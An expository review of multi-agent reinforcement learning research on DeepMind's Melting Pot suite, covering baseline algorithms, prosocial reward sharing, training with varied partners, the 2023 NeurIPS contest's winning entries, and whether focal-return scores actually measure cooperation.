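The simplest agent is the actor-critic baseline. Leibo and colleagues called it A3C in 2021, after the older algorithm it was based on. Agapiou and colleagues renamed it ACB in 2022 because it by then had little in common with the original and the name was confusing people. V-MPO, a newer method, had done very well on single-agent tasks. It learns mostly from the actions that did best compared with the critic's estimate, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update.

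OPRE is the only one of the three that its inventors designed for games with several players. It splits the policy into 16 *options*, each a different way of responding to the others. During training it has access to what the co-players observe, which makes it easier to learn which option suits the situation. In the test it must choose from its own observations. If x is the agent's own history and x′ is what the co-players observe, the two stages are

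training: π(a | x, x′) = Σ_z q(z | x′) η(a | x, z)

test: μ(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) η(a | x, z),

where η gives the probability of each action a under option z, and q and p are the probabilities of choosing that option. Training pulls p towards q. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an agent might learn to start collecting paper after a glimpse of its opponent near the rocks.

DeepMind also trained a prosocial variant of each algorithm on the group's average reward, except in zero-sum games, where that average is always zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of the usual length in 2021. In most games, each player was a separate agent with its own network.

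### The results of 2021 and 2022

V-MPO had the highest average score in 2021, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO led because it did better in the competitive ones. In one King of the Hill scenario, where a single tested agent joins three unfamiliar teammates, V-MPO gained 402.4 points, while OPRE lost 12.2 and A3C lost 44.6.

In 2022, ACB ranked first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB moved ahead mainly because they had added PopArt, which rescales the critic's estimates. In 2021, only V-MPO had PopArt. Rewards reach hundreds of points in some Melting Pot games but only fractions of a point in others, and PopArt lets the same training settings work for both.

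OPRE also gained PopArt but still came last, so PopArt alone cannot explain the new ranking. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the new scenarios may be harder for OPRE, and that it may suffer in large groups because their version averages the information from all co-players. The games, bots and hardware also changed, so the ranking is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. The researchers describe the scores as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods achieve without careful tuning.

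In both 2021 and 2022, the agents performed close to random in Collaborative Cooking and Capture the Flag. The same was true of Running with Scissors in 2022 and of its eight-player version in 2021. The exploiters, which trained on the test scenarios, show that at least some of these scenarios were learnable. In one cooking scenario from 2021, no tested population earned more than 0.3 points per agent, while the exploiter earned 34.0. In one Capture the Flag scenario, the tested agents lost about 4 points each, while the exploiter gained 5.7. The cooking exploiter had an advantage because it learned beside bots that could already cook. Agents that start from scratch together may hardly ever deliver a dish, and they get no reward to learn from until they do.

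Coins was a failure of a different kind. The agents learned to collect coins, but not to leave their partner's coins alone.

### Why sharing rewards both helped and hurt

In the 2021 results, the prosocial variants did worse overall than their self-interested counterparts, although they often earned far more in self-play. The table gives the returns of ordinary and prosocial OPRE in three games.

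| Game and unfamiliar co-players | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, scenario | Prosocial, self-play | Prosocial, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: one visitor among seven hare hunters | 29.5 | 26.4 | 41.6 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: two defectors join six tested agents | 7.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 | 6.6 |
| Commons Harvest, Open: six greedy bots join the tested agents | 16.2 | 16.7 | 64.0 | 10.4 |
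| Prisoner's dilemma: one visitor among seven unconditional cooperators | 7.1 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 5.5 |

The prosocial agents earned less than the ordinary agents in all four scenarios. This comparison is fairer than one between the prosocial agents' scenario and self-play scores, because a drop from self-play doesn't in itself mean the agents failed. No population could keep harvesting 64 apples each with six greedy bots in the orchard.

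The first three rows fit Leibo and colleagues' explanation that these agents had learned only to cooperate. A prosocial visitor that keeps hunting stag among hare hunters gets almost nothing, and two defectors are enough to erase prosocial agents' entire advantage in the prisoner's dilemma.

Exploitation does not explain the last row, because unconditional cooperators exploit hardly anyone. A visitor that cooperated with them should have earned about 3 points per encounter, as it did with its usual partners. Instead it earned 5.5 points in a whole episode, less than it would have earned from two such encounters. Stag Hunt showed a similar result, with prosocial OPRE earning 16.4 points among seven stag hunters and ordinary OPRE earning 34.1. These agents appear to have been bad at the game itself once they were away from their usual partners.

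Leibo and colleagues' other explanation may account for this. When players share rewards, an agent cannot easily tell which rewards it helped to earn. In Clean Up, for example, seven players who share rewards each get a seventh of a point whenever one of them eats an apple, even those standing still. Some agents may therefore learn to let the others do the work, which researchers call the *lazy agent* problem. The result in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles is consistent with this explanation. Players' interests mostly align there, and a population in self-play meets no unfamiliar defectors, yet prosocial OPRE earned 5.1 points in self-play, compared with 237.9 for ordinary OPRE.

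Reward sharing also makes Clean Up learnable, because an agent that cleans the river is rewarded when others eat apples. All three ordinary algorithms earned 0.0 in self-play there, while the prosocial variants earned between 36.9 and 188.6. In Commons Harvest: Open, ordinary training made agents do worse than acting at random. The self-interested agents learned to strip the patches and ended with about 16 points, compared with an average of 30.0 for random agents and at least 51 for prosocial ones.

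Even in Clean Up, ordinary OPRE beat prosocial OPRE in three scenarios, by 330.6 to 290.7 in one of them. A free rider, which leaves the cleaning to others, does well as long as the bots clean.

Agapiou and colleagues again found in 2022 that prosocial agents did worse overall and that only they made real progress in Clean Up. But the prosocial variants now also did best in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, two of the games in which they had been fragile a year earlier. The new bots, the changed rules or PopArt could each explain this change. The broad lesson that agents need to balance self-interest and concern for the group depending on their partners still holds, but it is much less certain that prosocial training fails in any particular game.

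The main score also leaves out a benefit of prosocial training. In the 2021 scenarios where Leibo and colleagues measured it, the bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents. Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking were exceptions, because the prosocial agents there had not learned to do anything useful.

### Practising with stored policies

If agents fail because they have met too few kinds of partner, an obvious remedy is to train them with a wider variety. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) does this through ranked policy memory, a method that keeps old copies of the agents' policies and brings them back as practice partners. It builds on MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm in which the agents act separately but a single critic learns from all their observations and actions.

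1. After each update, the method records the agents' return in training and rounds it to an interval of width ψ. That interval is the policy's rank.
2. It stores the policies under that rank.
3. At the start of an episode, with probability 0.5, it replaces all the agents' current policies with stored ones. For each player it first draws a rank at random, and then a policy from that rank.
4. The learning agents train on what happens in these mixed groups.

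Drawing the rank first keeps low-ranked policies from dominating the sample. In Stag Hunt, the memory ended up with over 600 low-ranked policies, because agents play badly for much of their early training. Drawing from the whole memory without choosing a rank first would mostly return these policies. When Qiu and colleagues removed the ranks, the return fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in Pure Coordination, but only from 10.56 to 9.78 in the prisoner's dilemma.

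The method was tested on six substrates, with one scenario each, after 200 million frames of training. It improved on plain MAPPO by up to about 402% on average. This percentage can mislead because several of the baselines were close to random play, and any real gain over a very small score is a large percentage.

The choice of scenarios also matters, because none of the six has a bot that defects, attacks or retaliates. They therefore do not test the weakness that Leibo and colleagues found in prosocial agents. In Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up, the bots play dove, cooperate and keep cleaning, respectively, and the best response is to take advantage of them. In Stag Hunt, seven bots hunt stag and the visitor should join in. In the two coordination games, seven of the eight players are familiar.

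The returns are also low by the standards of 2021. Qiu and colleagues' descriptions match three scenarios for which Leibo and colleagues published raw returns:

| Scenario | A3C (2021) | OPRE (2021) | Ranked policy memory (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: visiting seven cooperators | 30.9 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| Stag Hunt: visiting seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 34.1 | about 14 |
| Pure Coordination: one unfamiliar bot among eight players | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.76 |

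The ordinary baselines earned two to five times as much as ranked policy memory, but they also had five times as much training. Ranked policy memory might have won with a billion steps, so the table does not show that it is a bad idea. Still, the gap shows that a gain over a weak baseline reveals little about how good a method is. Qiu and colleagues also built their own OPRE agent on MAPPO, and it played almost at random in Chicken. Its result has little to do with that of DeepMind's agent of the same name.

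Performance also depends heavily on ψ. In the prisoner's dilemma, widening the interval from 0.02 to 5 cut the return from 10.56 to 4.24. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good value takes several attempts. They report these comparisons on the test scenarios, so anyone who used them to choose ψ would be tuning the agents to the test.

### Practising with opposites

An agent's old policies cover only behaviour it has already shown, so a population that settled early on playing dove will have few old policies that play hawk. To overcome this limit, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) deliberately train practice partners that differ from the learners in *Bidirectional Distillation*.

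At each iteration, their method, BiDist, randomly assigns some of the players to a second network with parameters φ, while the rest use the learning network with parameters θ. Two kinds of update alternate. In *forward distillation*, the second network copies the learners, and because it does so only at intervals, it lags behind them and resembles their recent past. In *reverse distillation*, it moves away from them. Both updates use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

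D(π_θ ‖ π_φ) = Σ_a π_θ(a | o) log [π_θ(a | o) / π_φ(a | o)].

The forward update reduces the divergence between the learner and its partner, and the reverse update increases it. In a simplified example, a learner plays dove with probability 0.9 and hawk with probability 0.1. A perfect copy has a divergence of 0, a partner that chooses at random has about 0.37, and one that plays hawk nine times in ten has about 1.76. The reverse update therefore moves the partner past random play to the opposite preference, whereas simply encouraging variety would move it only as far as fifty-fifty.

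In the real games, however, the network chooses between movements and beams, not between hawk and dove. Feng and colleagues show that the partner's preferred action changed from number 6 to number 2, out of eight. A partner that turns left where the learner would step forward acts differently, but may not be following a different social strategy.

They tested BiDist on five substrates from the 2022 release with five scenarios each, a much broader test than Qiu and colleagues'. BiDist had the highest return in 22 of the 25 scenarios. When they left out the reverse step in Pure Coordination, the method did about as well as ranked policy memory, which suggests that the unfamiliar partners were responsible for the gain there. The published scores are rescaled among the six methods, so they show how BiDist compares with the others but not whether it played well. In Coins, for example, BiDist scored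 at least 0.97 in every scenario, but plain MAPPO also scored between 0.73 and 0.97.

Ranked policy memory did surprisingly badly in this comparison, earning less than plain MAPPO in 15 of the 25 scenarios, including all five in Chicken and four of the five in Coop Mining. Its success in 2022 may have depended on the six scenarios used then. It may also have been at a disadvantage here because Feng and colleagues kept each baseline's published settings, while Qiu and colleagues had chosen ψ separately for each game and had never tried Coop Mining or Coins.

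### Predicting what a partner will do

Another approach is to help the agent work out whom it is playing with. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores what other players did in past situations. For each co-player, the agent finds the stored situations that best match its current view and predicts the most common action among them. A *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the parameters of another network, then uses these predictions to set the first two layers of the agent's policy. This lets the agent change how it responds during an episode without further training.

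After 500 million frames of training, the method had a higher average return than ranked policy memory in all six games compared, for example 233 against 152 in Clean Up and 12.3 against 9.8 in the prisoner's dilemma. In Stag Hunt and Pure Coordination, however, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation across ranked policy memory's four training runs. The returns in Stag Hunt were 14.6 ± 1.3 against 13.7 ± 2.2. The hypernetwork seems to be essential, because without it the return in Stag Hunt fell to about 7, well below that of ranked policy memory.

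The paper is unclear about which substrates the agents trained on before the test. Its main text describes training on six substrates and testing in one scenario from each, as Qiu and colleagues did. But an appendix describes training on five substrates and testing on the sixth, which would be far harder because the agent would face unfamiliar rules as well as unfamiliar partners. Ranked policy memory scored nearly the same here as in its original paper (13.7 against about 14 in Stag Hunt), which would be odd if the agents had never played the game.

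*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also relies on predicting the partner. It tests its agents in Coop Mining with three of the official bots and reports the best result among the methods compared. Its version of the game has only two players, so a third miner cannot spoil a joint attempt to mine gold, which is one of the two ways to fail in the original. The paper warns against comparing its results across benchmarks.

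### When researchers change the test

Many papers that use Melting Pot do not test agents with unfamiliar partners. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) train agents that learn a model of their world and communicate with one another while playing. They state that they are interested in cooperative performance and omit the test scenarios. They also give each player the sum of everyone's rewards, which removes any conflict of interest. CoDreamer clearly beat a standard method on these image-based games after 500,000 steps, one two-thousandth of DeepMind's training budget. This is some evidence that the agents learn quickly, but it doesn't show how they would cope with unfamiliar partners.

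*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports the average reward of all agents. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) calls Bach or Stravinsky, Collaborative Cooking: Circuit, and Clean Up "scenarios", though in Melting Pot's terms they are substrates. One version of its method scores 100 in all three, and an older algorithm scores 0. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* holds out two of the twelve personalities that its policy can adopt, rather than a set of partners, for the test.

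| Work | Substrates | What is unfamiliar in the test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | 21 | bots, in about 85 scenarios | mean return of the tested agents |
| Qiu and colleagues | 6 | bots, in one scenario per game | mean return of the tested agents |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | bots, in five scenarios per game | the same, rescaled among six methods |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | co-players, and possibly the game | return |
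| Toledo and Prorok | 4 | nothing | summed reward of all players, rescaled |
| *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* | 3 | two personalities | how distinguishable the personalities are |

Researchers are free to use the games for other purposes, and a single group rarely has the compute to run a billion steps per agent on 50 substrates. But "generalization" in these papers can mean generalization to a new partner, a new game or a new personality, and an improvement in one kind is not evidence of an improvement in another.

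Even papers that follow the original procedure differ in ways that affect the result. Some use the 2021 release and others its 2022 replacement. Qiu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues let all their agents share one network, while DeepMind usually trained a separate network for each player, which exposes the agents to some variety from the start. A researcher who tests one scenario per game can also easily pick the one that suits the method, even unintentionally.

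Agapiou and colleagues included standard evaluation scripts in the 2022 release so that others could combine results from many papers, which would require raw returns from the same scenarios. Feng and colleagues tested more scenarios than the other papers on new training methods described here, but their main results table gives only rescaled scores, so readers can't use it to compare BiDist with agents not included in the table.

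## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and its winning entries

For almost three months in 2023, dozens of teams worked on the same Melting Pot test, so their results are much easier to compare than those of separate papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation (a British charity), MIT and Google DeepMind organised the contest for the NeurIPS conference to advance multi-agent reinforcement learning. Several teams beat the published baselines with agents that learned, but the winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand.

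### Four games and three phases

The contest used four substrates: Clean Up with seven players, the prisoner's dilemma with eight, Territory: Rooms with nine, and Allelopathic Harvest with sixteen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023) describes them as settings where agents have to cooperate to get a high return, for example by punishing defectors. Each team submitted one population per substrate. If a population was a single agent, copies of it filled all the focal slots.

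AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, allowed each team two submissions a day. The contest had three phases, for which Trivedi and colleagues give these figures:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

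During development, teams could read the code of the public bots and use the public scenarios however they liked. In the ten-day practice phase, they could still change their agents and saw their scores on three held-out scenarios per substrate, but they couldn't see the bots. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and only the best result counted. The final test included the 12 practice scenarios, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of it.

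A score of 1 in a scenario meant matching the best baseline that DeepMind had published in 2022. AIcrowd averaged the scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates, so each substrate had a weight of one quarter in the final score.

Agents could not exchange messages or connect to the internet, and each had one processor core and 3 GB of memory. To help teams with little computing power, the organisers supplied code that shrank the agents' view from 88 × 88 pixels to 11 × 11, or one pixel per cell of the game world. They found that the smaller view sped up training without significantly affecting performance.

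The release notes in Ecosyste.ms list two mistakes in the final test. One Clean Up scenario used the wrong bot, and one Territory scenario was an exact copy of another. Because the test had 51 scenarios, these mistakes probably made little difference to the ranking.

### The results

The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, though many never submitted an agent. The team Marlshmallows won with a hand-written program. Team rookie, three students at Xiamen University who combined learning with hand-written rules, reports that it came second. The teams ranked in the same order when compared by interquartile mean.

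Both leading teams' performance varied widely across the substrates. Trivedi and colleagues estimated ability profiles for eight submissions, and the winner's was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma. Rookie did well in Clean Up and Territory but badly in Allelopathic Harvest, where one of the lower-ranked teams had the highest estimate.

A score above 1 was also a modest achievement in some respects, because DeepMind had not carefully tuned the baselines. In the data that Tešić and colleagues later analysed, 26 submissions averaged about 1.2, which exceeds the best baseline by a fifth of the gap between the best and worst baselines.

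### How the winning program worked

Marlshmallows wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate and published the code. Trivedi and colleagues describe the logic in their report. In Clean Up, the agents first have to agree on who will clean the river, which they do without any messages:

1. All the tested agents walk to the west wall and line up side by side.
2. At step 35, the two agents closest to the water become cleaners. The others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that failed to reach the wall in time becomes an additional cleaner.
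3. A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps while in the water, or if it has seen enough other players in the water during the past 20 steps. "Enough" means two for the first cleaner and any latecomers, and three for the second cleaner.
4. It returns to cleaning once it has been on the grass for three steps without seeing an apple.

When a trained population has fixed roles, a random draw from it may include no cleaner. The line-up avoids this problem because the Marlshmallows agents all follow the same program and take on roles only after the draw. If at least two of them reach the wall, the group has its two cleaners.

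The limits of two and three adapt the plan to different bots. Suppose four tested agents share the river with three free riders that never clean. Each of the two cleaners sees only one other player in the water, so both keep working. If instead several of the bots join in whenever somebody else cleans, the first cleaner leaves once it sees two others in the water, and the second leaves when it sees three. The bots can then keep one another cleaning while all the tested agents eat. Trivedi and colleagues saw contest agents do this in recordings. The agents lined up to recognise each other, got the bots to start cleaning and then switched to eating.

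Territory needed a different signal because players start in separate rooms. Each tested agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a bot. The agent then walks to the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot, and claims it. At step 70, it starts destroying walls to reach more land.

An agent can see only about four of the other eight players at the start, so the program also has a greeting for later meetings. When two players first see each other, each must fire its claiming beam to show that it is a teammate. The tested agents use the beam for nothing else after the opening, and each has at most eight others to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times is a bot.

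The agent finds its way using *breadth-first search*. It checks every cell it can reach in one step, then every cell it can reach in two, and so on, so the first route it finds to a goal is a shortest one. It treats walls, other players and any cell a bot could hit with its zapping beam as obstacles. When the agent can reach a bot, it attacks. It tracks when the bot last fired, because a player cannot fire again immediately. If the agent is injured or has just fired, it retreats to the reachable place farthest from all the bots in view.

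The rules for Allelopathic Harvest are shorter. An agent goes to the nearest ripe berry. If it sees none, it replants the nearest non-red berry as red. It zaps any green player that comes within range on the way. The team also submitted a version that favours green.

### A second hand-written program

Team monkey_king, which finished in the top six, also wrote rules for each substrate. Its program reads the colour of a few chosen pixels in each cell to work out what is there, including which way another player is facing. This requires the full-size image.

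In Clean Up, monkey_king's agents line up by the river within 30 steps and then divide the work according to how many teammates they count. A group of two has one eater and one conditional cleaner, which switches between cleaning and eating depending on how much dirt or how many apples it has seen recently. A group of three has one permanent cleaner and two eaters. Larger groups have one permanent cleaner and one conditional cleaner, and the rest eat. An agent knocked out by a bot on the way to the line becomes a conditional cleaner.

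The two programs differ most in Territory. Where Marlshmallows' agents start breaking into other rooms at step 70, monkey_king's begin by painting only their own walls and then stand guard in the middle of the room:

- From step 35, an agent retaliates if a neighbour paints one of its walls, by painting that wall back and painting the neighbour's side as well. If somebody starts breaking through a wall, it waits at the damaged spot and zaps the intruder.
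- From step 100, it also claims unoccupied walls next to its room.
- From step 200, it invades the room above if most of the walls there are unclaimed, and then looks for another room in the same state.

This plan suits the public scenarios quite well. The agent eventually takes the walls that an idle bot leaves unclaimed, and it is already guarding the wall when an aggressive bot arrives.

In Allelopathic Harvest, every monkey_king agent plants red, even if it prefers green, so the tested agents never work against each other. Agents that prefer green still go for green berries first when they eat. Because the planting rule is fixed, agents that visit a population of green planters keep planting red instead of adopting the local convention.

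### Learning with a shared reward

Rookie's entry used learning but still relied heavily on hand-written rules. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) describe how they labelled 1,000 game images by hand and used them to train a network that recognises what is in each cell. A second network, with a memory, estimates the reward each available action will lead to.

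The agents learned together through a *value decomposition network*. Let Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ) be the estimate for agent i when it has seen the history τᵢ and takes action uᵢ. The method assumes that the value of everyone's actions together is the sum

Q_tot = Σᵢ Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ),

and trains this sum to match the target

y = r + γ max Q′_tot,

where r is the reward of all the agents added together, γ is a discount on future reward, and Q′_tot is the estimated total at the next step.

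Suppose one agent values cleaning at 5 and eating at 3, and another values them at 1 and 4. The best total is 5 + 4 = 9, and the agents reach it if each picks its own best action. They can therefore learn from a shared reward and still act separately in the test. But a plain sum cannot directly represent how the value of one agent's cleaning depends on whether another is cleaning at the same time, so each agent has to judge that from what it sees.

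In Clean Up, Qin and colleagues ranked first at the time of writing, using a shared reward and few additional rules. They trained four learning agents with one simple scripted player that collected apples, and penalised agents for standing in an empty orchard or a clean part of the river. The success of the shared reward is not very surprising, because DeepMind's prosocial agents had also made progress in Clean Up by learning from one.

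In the other substrates, the team added rules, which it called *prior strategies*, that restrict what the network may do. In Territory, rookie's agents start by painting only the middle of each of their four walls. They treat anyone who does the same as a teammate and then try to take territory from the others.

For Allelopathic Harvest, the team planned for its agents to signal to each other by turning blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were mostly one colour, so that they would not zap each other by mistake. But the team had swapped the codes for red and blue in its software and noticed only on the last day of the competition. The team blames this error for its poor result in that game.

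### Learning with hand-made rewards

Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam, which also finished in the top six, used little or no hand-written behaviour in the test. They put most of their knowledge of the games into the rewards their agents received in training.

Tess-v1 trained its agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The team watched what they learned and adjusted the rewards when the agents went wrong. Its reward for Clean Up addresses the delay between cleaning the river and eating the apples. Whenever any agent eats an apple, the training software also rewards the agents that cleaned in the last ten steps. An agent therefore gains nothing by firing its cleaning beam at random and has to learn where cleaning helps.

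In Allelopathic Harvest, self-play made the team's agents lose a useful skill. Agents initially earned 1 point for eating a berry, 1 for replanting one as red, and 1 for zapping a player that planted another colour. They zapped too often, so the team lowered that reward to 0.5 and raised the one for eating to 1.25. But with self-play alone, every agent eventually planted red, which left nobody to zap, and the agents lost the skill of zapping. The team solved this by adding players that acted at random, at first eight alongside eight learners and later twelve alongside four.

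MeltingTeam started from the methods in DeepMind's 2022 paper. It used actor-critic algorithms with PopArt, which rescales the critic's estimates. The team had to lower PopArt's learning rate in Territory because the agents otherwise settled early for staying in their own rooms.

To give its agents more varied partners, the team invented *personas*. At the start of each training episode, an agent was randomly assigned to be either prosocial, gaining reward when the population's average reward rose, or antisocial, losing reward when that average rose. This resembles training methods that pair agents with stored or deliberately different partners, but it changes the partners' rewards instead of copying or reversing their actions.

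MeltingTeam also tried training with the bots from the public scenarios, which the contest allowed. This slowed training and didn't help much, so the team left it out of its final entry. The team blamed the slowdown on difficulties with its own implementation, so the result is weak evidence that practising with the test's own bots is useless.

MeltingTeam trained for Territory in stages of increasing difficulty. First, one agent learned to break walls and claim land while the other players stood idle. Two copies of it then trained together among seven idle players, with extra rewards for zapping others and penalties for being zapped. A last stage with three or four learning agents brought only small improvements. Tess-v1 used a similar mix of solo and group training, with one active agent in three training worlds and all nine active in a fourth.

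### Different answers to the prisoner's dilemma

The teams disagreed most about the prisoner's dilemma. Rookie and MeltingTeam both thought the ideal agent would cooperate with its teammates and defect on the bots, or at least cooperate less with them. To do this, the agents would have to recognise their teammates, and neither team found a way to make them do so in that game.

MeltingTeam settled for agents that always cooperate. It rewarded them only for mutual cooperation and penalised them for taking more than one object, because agents that took more left none for others. Tess-v1 also gave its agents a large reward for entering an encounter as a cooperator. Monkey_king's agents cooperate until they have experienced five defections, and then defect. Rookie assigned each player to cooperate or defect when it entered the game, and did not let defectors start encounters, to make them less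 likely to hurt their teammates.

Marlshmallows' agents prefer the red "defect" objects and take green "cooperate" ones only if they see no red. They look for an encounter as soon as they have collected two of either kind. If two teammates meet after each has picked up two reds, both earn about 1.69. Monkey_king's agents collect five objects first, and two of them would earn about 2.84 each if all their objects were green.

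Against a steady cooperator with four green objects and one red, a Marlshmallows agent earns 3.75. Its agents also spend less time collecting, so they may fit in more encounters. But only one of this game's six public scenarios has the tested agents visit a population of unconditional cooperators. Three involve bots that stop cooperating after one to three defections, and in the other two most of the players are teammates. The preference for red probably explains much of the winner's weakness in this game.

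### Why the hand-written rules won

AIcrowd introduced the contest by asking for creative solutions in multi-agent reinforcement learning, but its *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) let participants design their agents however they liked. Hand-written programs were therefore allowed, and they had several advantages.

The most basic advantage of hand-written rules was that people could understand the games. A trained agent has to discover from images and rewards that a dirty river stops apples from growing, while a programmer can read this in the documentation and write a rule for it. The four substrates have fairly simple rules, and Trivedi and colleagues think that trained agents might have done better in games that were more intricate or harder to understand.

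The held-out scenarios also resembled the public ones, so a programmer who had studied the public bots knew that reciprocators, free riders and aggressors were likely to appear in the final. The organisers later concluded that they had underestimated how similar the two sets were.

Teams could also make up to 160 submissions between 31 August and 18 November. Each development score came from only four episodes per scenario, which makes its random error about 4.5 times as large as with 80, but teams could run the public scenarios on their own computers as often as they liked. Hand-coded agents are easier to refine this way than learning agents. A programmer who sees two agents cleaning when one would be enough can change a number and test again at once, while a team with a learning agent often has to adjust a reward and train again, which may make other behaviour worse. Trivedi and colleagues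 attribute much of the winner's success to repeated refinement.

Hand-written programs were particularly good at recognising teammates. Since the same team supplied all the focal agents, it could give them a private signal, such as a line at a wall or a burst of paint. The bots didn't share this signal, so the agents could use it to decide whom to trust, although a private convention is normally a weakness in a test with strangers. Agents that learn from reward alone would have to discover such a signal by chance and learn to respond to it at the same time, which is much harder.

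The organisers had not foreseen that agents would exploit the difference between focal players and bots. They had assumed that learning agents would not do so, and had not considered hand-written ones. The main score counted only the focal players' returns, so agents could gain by favouring their teammates even when this harmed the bots.

The result is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning cannot handle these games. Learning entries also finished above the best baseline, some despite software errors and a lack of time. The two approaches overlapped too, since rookie wrote its signals by hand and the other learning teams designed separate rewards for each game.

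Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use more varied scenarios and measure social welfare in more than one way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on the successor contest, which tested language-model agents in text-based scenarios rather than harder Melting Pot games.

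## Does a high score show cooperation?

Trivedi and colleagues, who ran the 2023 contest, argue that a population does well in Melting Pot when its members are good at finding ways to cooperate with each other and with strangers, and conclude that the suite measures *cooperative intelligence*. But their contest results are some of the best evidence that a high score can also come from something else.

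### From the definition to the formula

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to pursue its own goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many different environments and partners. They adapted this from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Social welfare here is the sum of all players' expected returns, including those of the bots:

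w(π) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(π).

To turn the definition into a number, they average over scenarios:

CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S).

F is a training method, F(M) is the population it produces for substrate M, and R̄ is the focal per-capita return in scenario S. P is a probability distribution over scenarios that matter for research on cooperation. The integral is a weighted average, which the contest approximated with 51 scenarios.

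Social welfare is part of the definition but has disappeared from the formula, which averages only the tested agents' returns. Trivedi and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting P to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. But an agent that can do so may still have a more profitable option. The formula matches the definition only if:

- tested agents cannot raise their own return by making the group as a whole worse off;
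- their return depends on how they deal with strangers, and not just with each other;
- they earn it through an ability that would carry over to other scenarios;
- the chosen scenarios represent a wide range of environments and partners.

The returns must also be comparable between scenarios, which rescaling achieves only in part.

The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the first of these conditions. In one of the contest's public scenarios, the tested agents visit bots that always cooperate, and in another, bots that always defect visit the tested agents. The table shows the points from one encounter if both players commit fully to their choice.

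| Bot | Tested agent | Tested agent's points | Bot's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| cooperates | defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| defects | cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A tested agent that defects against a cooperative bot gets 5 points instead of 3, while their combined score falls from 6 to 5. The formula therefore assigns more cooperative intelligence to an agent that exploits its partner than to one that doesn't. Using the combined score instead would reward an agent for letting defectors exploit it. The focal return favours cooperation in this game only when the bots punish defection, as the grim reciprocators do.

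### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal returns of the top 12 contest teams with the returns of the bots they met. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The problem was particularly severe with hand-written programs. In one recorded episode of Territory, two tested agents worked together to remove the only bot and then shared the land.

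Those two agents did cooperate, but only with each other. Tested agents outnumber bots in ten of the contest's 22 public scenarios, so teamwork among them can account for much of an entry's score. Trivedi and colleagues were aware that social skills can be "dual-use". For example, the ability to make credible commitments helps an agent keep a peaceful agreement but also carry out a threat.

Even the total return might hardly change after an attack like this. Suppose three players each own ten walls and each earn 100 points over 1,000 steps. If two of them remove the third at the start and take five of its walls each, they earn 150 points each and the total is still 300. But Nash welfare, the product of the returns, falls from 1,000,000 to 0, and Rawlsian welfare, the lowest return, falls from 100 to 0. Trivedi and colleagues mention both measures but chose the sum for simplicity.

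Low returns for the bots do not always indicate aggression. Land in Territory is limited, so even a peaceful agent that claims unoccupied walls leaves fewer for everyone else. In Clean Up, some tested agents got the bots to clean the river and then spent their time eating. The organisers do not consider this necessarily antisocial.

But in 2021, Leibo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in agents unrelated to the contest. Their prosocial variants usually left the bots better off than the self-interested agents did, yet scored lower overall. Even without hand-written rules, then, agents with a higher focal return can benefit others less.

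### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues concluded from the contest that hand-written policies had overfitted to the focal return more than learned ones had. They also concluded that entries should have been ranked by substrate on more varied scenarios, and that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour.

Hand-written programs probably don't cause the problem, because any team that wants a high focal return has the same incentives. MeltingTeam, whose agents learned, also wanted them to defect against bots in the prisoner's dilemma, but the agents could not tell bots from teammates. Tess-v1, another learning team, gave its agents 1 point in training for removing a player in Territory and 0.75 for capturing a wall. A better learning algorithm might find these strategies without help from a programmer.

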